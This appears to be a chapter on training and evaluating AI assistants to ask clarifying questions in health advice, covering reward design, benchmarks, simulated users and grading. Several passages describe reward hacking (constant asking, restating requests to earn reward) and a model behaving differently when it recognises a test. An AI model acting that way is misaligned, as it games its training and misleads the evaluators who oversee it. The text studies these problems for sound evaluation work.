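*ProMed* (2025), a training method for medical models, is meant to calculate the weights instead of leaving them to an expert. It rewards questions for how much new information they bring in and how important that information is to the case. It measures importance with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. A fact's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding it, taken over every possible order in which the facts could arrive.

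Suppose a model has a 20% chance of diagnosing a painful arm correctly. Learning only that the pain is in the hand, or only that the fingers click, doesn't change that chance, but learning both raises it to 90%. The fact learned second therefore adds all 70 points. Each fact comes second in one of the two possible orders, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 35 points. A reward based only on the next diagnosis would give the first question no credit, so the model might never learn to ask it.

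This still values a fact by how much it improves the answer, not by how much harm it prevents. If the training score counts a missed cold and a missed bleed as one wrong answer each, a Shapley value based on that score will too.

A single reward at the end of a conversation also makes it hard for a model to learn what went wrong. It may have asked a good question when it already had enough information, or a useless one when it needed help. CIGAsk, a method from September 2026, gives separate rewards for when to ask and what to ask. This could help with the weakness in the picture experiment, where the assistant learned to ask better questions without practising when to stop.

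AskBench (2026) takes a more direct approach. It turns ordinary questions and answers into conversations with a checklist of points the assistant has to clear up, and training rewards the assistant for covering them. Some requests lack a necessary detail, and others contain a false assumption that the assistant has to correct. The checklist makes the reward easy to understand because a developer can see which points the assistant missed. But the assistant can only learn to ask about the kinds of things that a person or a model included in the checklist.

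All these methods concentrate on asking, but an adviser can also guess or give a conditional answer. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-Play* (December 2025) trains an assistant to choose among the three. One model plays the user and another plays the assistant. Before each conversation, the assistant receives two numbers: a penalty for every question it asks and a penalty for every word it writes. Its reward is

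$$\text{reward} = \text{accuracy} - c_q \times \text{questions} - c_w \times \text{words}$$

where *c*<sub>q</sub> and *c*<sub>w</sub> are the two penalties. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings. A guess takes 20 words and is right half the time, an answer that covers both readings takes 50 words and is always right, and a question followed by an answer takes 30 words and is also always right. These figures are illustrative:

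| Penalties | Guess | Cover both readings | Ask first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 per question, 0.001 per word | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 per question, 0.01 per word | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 per question, 0.02 per word | 0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |

The first row could describe someone reading on a large screen, who can skip the part that doesn't apply to them. The second could describe someone listening to a voice assistant, for whom a long answer is tedious. In the third, the person has so little patience for questions or long answers that a guess is best. The researchers found that the trained assistant changed its behaviour predictably with the penalties, including penalties not used in training. A developer could therefore use one model for both the screen and the voice assistant.

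### When the reward is wrong

ProactiveBench tests whether models that work with images ask for help when they need it, such as when something blocks the view of an object. The paper also describes training a model to ask. When a request for help earned the same reward as a correct answer, the model asked constantly and its accuracy fell to 5.4%.

A model that wants as much reward as possible should do exactly this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a request for help earns *r*. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* on average, so it should answer only when

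$$p > r$$

If *r* is 1, the assistant should never prefer to answer, because even an answer it is certain of earns no more than asking. If *r* is 0.6, it should ask whenever it is less than 60% sure. A lower reward stops the constant asking, but it also sets the same confidence threshold for every question, whether about an actor's name or a drug for a pregnant woman.

Rewarding the result of the whole conversation, minus a penalty for each question, is safer than rewarding questions themselves. A question then raises the reward only if it leads to a better answer. If every question earned a reward, the assistant could collect it by restating the request, as in "So you'd like to know whether you can take ibuprofen for your headache?" The person would say yes, and the assistant would have learned nothing new.

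An assistant can also ask a question and then assume the answer, as in "Do you take any blood thinners? Assuming you don't, ibuprofen is fine." This can be reasonable if the person notices the assumption. It becomes a fault when the assistant makes up a reply and treats it as something the person said. A training program should end the assistant's turn after a question that needs an answer, so that only the user can supply the missing fact.

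Rewarding the final result depends on a reliable simulated user. If the simulated user volunteers facts that the assistant never asked about, a vague question like "Anything else I should know?" will get the same reward as a precise one. Pranav M R and colleagues told their simulated user to answer only what the assistant asked, and checked its answers for extra details. But real people do volunteer facts, and an assistant trained only with users who never do might learn to extract every fact by direct questioning and never let the person talk freely.

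### Instructions, training or calculation

Calculating the value of each question while the conversation is going on avoids some of these problems, because the model can simulate the possible replies, as REVOIR does. The three approaches have different strengths:

| | Written instructions | Training | Calculation before each reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Almost nothing | High once, then low | Low at first, then high for every reply |
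| New subjects | Easy to apply, but models follow them unevenly | Uncertain beyond the subjects in training | Works if the model can estimate probabilities and harms |
| Adjusting to the user | Change the wording | Retrain, unless the penalties are part of the input | Change the penalties |

Training takes computation up front, but it can reduce how much the assistant writes later. One run in the picture experiment used at most 76,800 conversations with a simulated user (300 rounds, 8 requests per round and 32 conversations per request). The trained assistant then produced about half as much text per session as the untrained one, counting the reasoning that the participant didn't see. Calculating which question to ask instead adds computation during each session. An assistant that considers five possible questions and five things the person might mean has to simulate 25 replies before it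 writes its own, then do the same on the next turn.

The case for training is weakest on whether the skill transfers to new subjects. Pranav M R and colleagues tested one small model on the same kind of task it had practised, and they acknowledge that results may differ on other tasks. An assistant that has learned to ask about the position of a cat may not have learned to ask about kidney disease. General habits, such as not asking for information already in the request, might carry over, but the model would probably have to learn elsewhere which facts matter in a new subject.

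Calculation is the most direct way to adjust to the user because the developer can change the penalty for a question for each person. The developer still needs a basis for setting that penalty, and a model can learn a lot from how the person responds. Pranav M R and colleagues describe a system for design work, A-MPQC, that moves between open, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions as the user answers or rejects them. In a medical conversation, someone who ignores "Tell me about your medicines" may still tap "yes" under "Do you take a blood thinner?"

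Most developers will need a combination of written instructions, training and calculation. A health assistant's written instructions could include the danger signs for headache, because there are few of them and doctors already know them. Relying on the model to rediscover them through rewards would be wasteful and risky. Training is better suited to questions that nobody could list in advance, and to teaching the assistant to use the answers it gets. The assistant could then save the full calculation for decisions that the person can't undo.

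Written rules also have the advantage that people can read them. If a pharmacy chain learns that a newly approved drug interacts badly with ibuprofen, it can add the drug's name that same afternoon to the question its assistant asks about medicines. A pharmacist can check the revised question without knowing how the model works.

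## Measuring whether an assistant asks at the right times

A pharmacist can judge the wording of a question by reading it, but that won't reveal whether an assistant asks it at the right moment. For that, an evaluator needs cases where the best move is clear, and a score that falls both when the assistant skips a useful question and when it asks a pointless one. The evaluator can proceed in four steps:

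1. Write each case in several versions, some complete and some with a fact missing.
2. Record whether the assistant asks, what it asks about, and how good its final advice is.
3. Subtract a penalty for each question, and see which assistant does best as the penalty rises.
4. Give clinicians the same test, then check the results with real users.

### Several versions of one case

The evaluator starts with a message that contains everything the adviser needs, then deletes one decision-relevant fact and leaves the rest alone. This makes a matched pair. If the assistant behaves differently in the two versions, the missing fact is the likely reason, because nothing else changed. For the headache message, a full set could look like this:

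| What the person says about medicines | What the message leaves out | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They take none | Nothing that matters | Yes to ibuprofen |
| They take warfarin, a blood thinner | Nothing that matters | Paracetamol instead |
| Nothing (they take none) | Regular medicines | Ask, or give a conditional answer |
| Nothing (they take warfarin) | Regular medicines | Ask, or give a conditional answer |
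| They take none | That stress brought on the headache | Yes to ibuprofen |

The two versions that state the medicines show whether that fact changes the advice. If clinicians would give the same advice in both, the evaluator should choose another fact to delete. These versions also test the assistant's knowledge. If an assistant recommends ibuprofen to someone who has just mentioned warfarin, asking about medicines won't improve its advice.

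The version without the cause of the headache identifies assistants that ask about anything missing. It also makes it harder for an assistant to do well by asking whenever a message is short, which would work if complete messages were always longer. Such shortcuts are a real risk, since Kamiński and colleagues found that a program that only checked which words occurred could detect incomplete requests as well as their more elaborate method. The evaluator can keep the lengths similar by replacing each deleted fact with an irrelevant one, such as what the person had for lunch.

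A few cases, like the toddler who has swallowed heart tablets, should call for urgent advice whatever the missing fact is. In those cases, asking first counts as a mistake.

### What to record

The evaluator should report a separate rate of asking for each kind of case, because an average can hide poor judgment. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports these rates for CIGAsk, the training method with separate rewards for when and what to ask. The test questions were about financial tables, and some of the questions didn't specify the year. Before training, a model instructed to choose between asking and answering asked for clarification more often on clear questions (41.0%) than on ambiguous ones (32.9%). The trained model asked on 26.0% of the clear questions and 87.3% of the ambiguous ones.

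That is a large improvement, but only about 16% of the questions in the collection are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, about 61% of the conversations in which the trained model asked for clarification began with a clear question. An assistant can therefore be good at spotting incomplete requests and still ask most of its questions of people who didn't need them.

The evaluator also has to check whether the assistant asked about the missing fact. "Can you tell me more about your headache?" counts as asking, but it probably won't reveal that the user takes warfarin. A conditional answer such as "yes, unless you take a blood thinner" needs its own category, because it covers the missing fact without a question. Many tests count it as a failure to ask.

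Finally, someone has to judge the advice itself, because an assistant may ask the right question, learn that the person takes warfarin, and still recommend ibuprofen.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often an assistant asks. If it asks in 80 of 100 incomplete cases, its true rate could be from 72% to 88%. Several versions of one case also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases. Yang and Wu allowed for this by keeping all versions of each patient's case together when they calculated their margins of error.

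### Why correct answers can mislead

Checking the final advice isn't enough to tell whether an assistant asks at the right times, because a model can often guess correctly without asking. The model that Huang and colleagues tested on MediQ did so in roughly 60% to 70% of cases with only the opening information. Luck doesn't explain this, because the model chose the correct option in at least two of four attempts on 61% to 74% of the questions, depending on the set.

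Suppose one assistant asks for the missing fact in half of the incomplete cases. If it is right 90% of the time when it has the fact and 60% when it doesn't, it will be right in 75% of these cases. Another assistant that never asks but guesses better could also reach 75%, although only the first would find out about an unusual patient.

The evaluator can fix this by using versions of a case that differ only in the hidden fact, as in the puzzles by Huang and colleagues. The two cases in the table where the person doesn't mention medicines are one such pair. The evaluator counts a pair as solved only if the assistant gives good advice in both versions, which a fixed guess can't do. In the earlier worked example, where 5% of people take a blood thinner, an assistant that says "yes" to everyone is right 95% of the time but would solve none of these pairs. An assistant that picks between the two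 answers at random would solve a quarter of them, so the evaluator should run each pair several times.

Warfarin appears in half the cases in these pairs, which is fine for testing whether an assistant can find that fact. To estimate how well the assistant would do in practice, the evaluator has to weight each version by how common it is. Otherwise the test will favour asking about rare dangers far too often.

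### Subtracting the question cost

Suppose half the cases in a test are incomplete. Advice is right 90% of the time when the assistant has the fact and 60% when it doesn't. Let *c* be the burden of asking a question, on a scale where right advice is worth 1 and wrong advice 0. If *c* is 0.1, asking ten people a question is as bad as giving one of them wrong advice. For simplicity, assume every question gets the missing fact if there is one.

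An assistant that never asks scores 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75. One that always asks is right 90% of the time but imposes the burden of a question, *c*, on every user, so it scores 0.90 − *c*.

A selective assistant asks in 80% of incomplete cases and 10% of complete ones. In the incomplete cases it is right 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 84% of the time, and across all cases it is right 87% of the time. It asks in 45% of all cases, so its score is 0.87 − 0.45*c*. A perfectly selective assistant would ask in all the incomplete cases and none of the complete ones, and would score 0.90 − 0.5*c*.

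| Question cost (*c*) | Never asks | Always asks | Selective | Perfectly selective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.870 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 0.750 | 0.850 | 0.848 | 0.875 |
| 0.10 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.850 |
| 0.15 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.803 | 0.825 |
| 0.20 | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.780 | 0.800 |
| 0.30 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.735 | 0.750 |

Each assistant's score, plotted against *c*, is a straight line that starts at the assistant's accuracy and falls more steeply the more often it asks. Leaving out the perfect assistant, always asking scores highest when *c* is below about 0.055, and never asking scores highest when *c* is above about 0.27. The selective assistant scores highest between those values, and its lead is largest at 0.15, where always asking and never asking score the same.

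An evaluator who ignores the penalty for asking questions, *c*, will conclude that the assistant that always asks is the best available. An evaluator who doesn't know *c* exactly can still draw a useful conclusion if they are confident it lies between 0.055 and 0.27.

The crossing points depend on the share of incomplete cases. If only 10% were incomplete, the selective assistant would score highest for *c* between about 0.007 and 0.14. A test in which half the cases are incomplete can therefore make frequent questions look better than they would be in ordinary use. If only three-quarters of the selective assistant's questions in incomplete cases sought the missing fact, its score would fall to 0.84 − 0.45*c*, and never asking would score higher once *c* exceeded 0.20.

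This score treats every wrong answer as equally bad. The evaluator should draw a separate graph for cases where a mistake could be dangerous. If wrong advice does ten times as much harm, a question with a *c* of 0.1 is as burdensome relative to that harm as one with a *c* of 0.01 in the original example, so always asking scores best.

### The same idea in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar graph for judging prediction models. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006, to show whether using a model to choose patients for treatment would do more good than treating everyone or no one. The method doesn't require one agreed figure for the harm of unnecessary treatment. Instead, it plots the model's net benefit over a range of treatment thresholds, written *p*<sub>t</sub>:

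$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{TP}}{n} - \frac{\text{FP}}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Out of *n* patients, following the model would mean treating TP who have the disease and FP who don't. With the earlier threshold of 20%, the fraction on the right is 0.25, which gives the same four-to-one trade-off.

The question-cost graph follows the same logic, with asking in place of treating. Let *π* be the share of cases that are incomplete, *s* the share of those in which the assistant asks, and *f* the share of complete cases in which it asks. Let *g* be the gain from having the fact, which is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 in the example. The assistant's advantage over one that never asks is

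$$\pi s\,(g-c) \;-\; (1-\pi) f\,c$$

Dividing by *g* − *c* gives the net benefit formula, with *p*<sub>t</sub> equal to *c*/*g*. If *c* is 0.1, a question is worth asking when the chance that a decision-relevant fact is missing exceeds the threshold of one-third. The selective assistant's net benefit is then 0.40 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.375, compared with 0.25 for always asking and zero for never asking. The three rank in the same order as in the table.

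A medical model gives each patient a probability, so doctors can treat fewer people as the threshold rises. Many assistants instead have one fixed habit of asking, whatever the penalty for each question, so their score plotted against the penalty is a single straight line. If an assistant can take the penalty as an input, like the one trained by self-play in the previous section, the evaluator should run it again at each penalty. A good assistant will ask less as the penalty rises, so its score will fall more slowly than it would with a fixed habit.

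### What existing tests measure

In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) limit how many questions a system can ask instead of subtracting a penalty for each one. The system estimates how much clarification would help with each request. The 10%, 20% or 30% of requests with the highest estimates then get a clarifying question and its answer, and Zhang and Choi measure how much accuracy improves.

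If an assistant can ask clarifying questions on only 30% of trivia requests, choosing those requests at random would produce 30% of the benefit of clarifying all of them. The best methods for choosing produced 49% with GPT-3. But none of the methods scored above 0.63 at identifying which answers clarification would improve, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models tested are now very old.

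A limit on questions can be converted into a penalty per question, *c*. When the limit rose from 20% to 30% of requests, the best methods' accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.0%. Ten more questions per 100 requests therefore produced 0.9 more right answers, so the extra questions were worth asking only if *c* was below 0.09.

Another model, which was given all the possible meanings, wrote the questions in this test. The test can therefore measure when an assistant decides to ask, but not how well it words the question.

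*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, tests assistants on questions they write themselves. It gave 25 models 500 requests that lacked crucial information. Each reply started with 10 points and lost 4 if its questions didn't ask for the most important missing fact. The average score was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored below 10%. The newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%.

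Every request in the set needed a question, so a model that asked everybody about everything important could get full marks. The improvement therefore doesn't necessarily show better judgment. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer, and they advise developers not to treat the scores as a target. They also found that one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, but its score fell with almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit. An evaluator should therefore test an assistant with the instructions it will have in the real product.

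OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known test of health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations, which cover seven themes. A grading model awards or deducts points using criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. One theme is context-seeking, or asking for missing information, which the survey said models of the time did unreliably.

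Current scores for the context-seeking theme are hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench and 36.6 on its hardest 1,000 conversations, but doesn't score context-seeking separately. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model that the South Korean company NAVER trained with examples encouraging it to ask about missing facts that could change the answer. Training raised the model's total score on the hard set from about 23 to 42, or from about 24 to 51 with extended reasoning. Those totals combine all the themes, so they can't show how much of the gain came from better questions.

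Reply length complicates these comparisons because a longer answer has more chances to earn points. To correct for this, OpenAI subtracts 3.92 points on the hard set for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points for shorter replies. NAVER doesn't adjust its scores for length, so a brief, well-chosen question may lose to a long answer that covers everything. OpenAI also thinks HealthBench is nearing the point where differences between the best models are mostly noise, and recommends a newer version for clinicians' requests.

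*DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a whole consultation. It turned 510 published case reports into lists of findings and used 225 of them to compare four models. Each model received the patient's first complaint and the final diagnosis. It then had up to 15 turns to request the history, examinations and tests that had led to the diagnosis. Another model answered each request with one finding from the report or replied that the information was unavailable.

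The models recovered between 58% and 67% of the findings. On 16 of the cases, the researchers also tried a fixed checklist that made the same requests for every patient. All four models did better than the checklist, but for GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 the difference could have been due to chance. A checklist is an easy and useful comparison for any test of this kind, because an assistant that can't beat one isn't adapting its questions to the person.

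Revealing the diagnosis prevents a lack of diagnostic skill from affecting the result, but it also means that the model's requests can't change its diagnosis. *DiagTrace* therefore measures how well a model retraces an investigation, rather than whether it knows when a question is worth asking. A sensible question may also get no credit because the published report left out the answer. The scoring gives pathology four times the weight of the patient's history, which would be a strange choice for a chat adviser that depends on what people tell it.

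| Test | Includes cases that need no question | Assistant writes the question | Someone answers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and Choi | Yes | No | Yes |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | No | Yes | No |
| HealthBench | Some | Yes | No |
| *DiagTrace* | No | Yes | Yes |

The CIGAsk experiments meet all three conditions, but they used questions with a known answer in a table or text. Anyone evaluating advice would have to build new cases.

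### Simulated users who help too much

In the worked example, the assistant gets the missing fact every time it asks a question. An unrealistically helpful simulated user can make an assistant look just as successful. In the CIGAsk experiments, for instance, the simulated user knew exactly what the person meant.

A simulated user may also reveal the hidden fact without being asked about it. If it mentions taking warfarin in reply to "How are you today?", the assistant gets credit for a question it never asked. The evaluator can check for this before the test by sending the simulated user a hundred vague or unrelated questions and counting how often it reveals the fact. Real users sometimes volunteer such facts too, but the simulated user shouldn't do so much more often.

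An evaluator could simulate users the way NAVER's training program does. The program sets how much each user reveals in the first message (little, some or everything), using probabilities based on nearly 11,000 real health conversations. It also saves some facts, such as a new test result, for later in the conversation. The evaluator could add users who don't know the answer to a question or get it wrong.

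Huang and colleagues varied the answers as well as the questions. One of their programs gives the answer that settles the problem fastest, another gives the answer that keeps the most possibilities open, and a third gives random answers, some of them uncertain. If an assistant does well only with the most helpful program, its score is weak evidence of how it would handle an awkward conversation.

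### Graders, and physicians who disagree

Having people grade thousands of replies is expensive, so most of these tests use a language model instead. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used three models to grade the same replies from 20 assistants to 610 mental health conversations. The graders ranked the assistants almost identically, but on a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores were on average about 0.12 higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's.

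In the worked example, the selective assistant's accuracy is only 0.12 higher than that of an assistant that never asks. The evaluator should therefore use the same graders for every assistant and never compare scores from different graders. Even then, the crossing points on the graph are less reliable than the ranking, because a grader that is generous to vague advice will make the missing fact look less important than it is.

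Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 replies. Individuals agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The grading model agreed with the human average at 0.58. These figures cover six kinds of behaviour, only one of which was asking clarifying questions. The raters were members of the public, who may not know which missing fact matters medically.

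Physicians may disagree about what to ask, too. Flathers and colleagues gave three clinicians the simpler task of deciding whether a conversation concerned mental health. Their agreement fell from 0.79 in the first round to 0.49 in the second, mainly because one clinician was more lenient.

Physicians may agree more readily if they are asked to choose advice instead of questions. The evaluator shows each physician the case with and without warfarin and records what they would recommend. If most change their advice, the fact is decision-relevant, even if some wouldn't have thought to ask about it. If physicians split, the evaluator should report the case separately and not penalise an assistant, whether or not it asks.

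### When a model recognises the test

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. OpenAI reports that its models may reason about how they will be graded, and lists this awareness as a limit on what its alignment tests can show. An assistant that recognises a health test might ask questions more carefully than it would with a real person. This can happen even if nobody trained it to cheat, because test cases often read like exam questions and call for a different style of reply.

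The evaluator can rewrite some cases the way people actually type, with spelling mistakes, missing punctuation and irrelevant complaints. If the assistant asks questions much less often in those versions, its results on the tidy versions are a poor guide to its normal behaviour. A developer can also compare the test results with how often the assistant asks questions in real conversations about similar problems.

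### Clinicians, then real users

Without a human comparison, it is hard to know whether asking in 80% of incomplete cases is good. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such comparison. Physicians wrote replies to health conversations, with unlimited time and access to the internet but not to AI. Other physicians then compared these with replies from several models. They found that failures to seek necessary context were less common in GPT-5.5 Instant's replies than in the physicians' replies.

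This result is surprising because doctors rely so much on the history, but the set-up may explain part of it. A physician who can send a stranger only one reply, and knows no answer will come back, may try to make it complete instead of asking the questions they would ask in a clinic. OpenAI doesn't give the rates or report how often either side asked unnecessary questions.

A fairer comparison would put clinicians in the same chat window as the assistant, with the same simulated user and the same limit on turns. Their results can then go on the same graph. Suppose clinicians ask in 60% of incomplete cases and 5% of complete ones, and otherwise do as well as the assistants in the worked example. They would score 0.84 − 0.325*c*, which beats the selective assistant only if *c* is above 0.24. Most people would be better off with the assistant's extra questions, but someone with very little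 patience would be better off with the clinicians' approach.

There is no agreed value for *c*, but an evaluator can estimate it by asking people how many questions they would answer to get better advice. Suppose someone would answer three questions, but not four, to raise their chance of good advice from 60% to 90%. If each question bothers them equally, their *c* is between 0.075 and 0.1. People may not behave as they say they would, so the evaluator should also record how long they take to reply and how many leave.

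The final check is a randomised trial with people who bring their own questions. One group gets the assistant that asks selectively, and the other gets a version that answers immediately, adding conditions where necessary. After getting advice, everyone fills in the same short list of facts, such as their medicines and whether they are pregnant. Clinicians then use all these facts to judge the advice, without knowing which version each person used. The lists also show how often real messages lack a fact that matters to the decision, which the evaluator needs to know to choose the right mix of cases for the graph.

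Such a trial would need about 165 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in good advice from 75% to 87%, as in the worked example. Detecting a reduction in harm would take tens of thousands of people. The evaluator should count everyone who started, including those who closed the window when the assistant asked its first question, and contact them to find out what they did about the problem.
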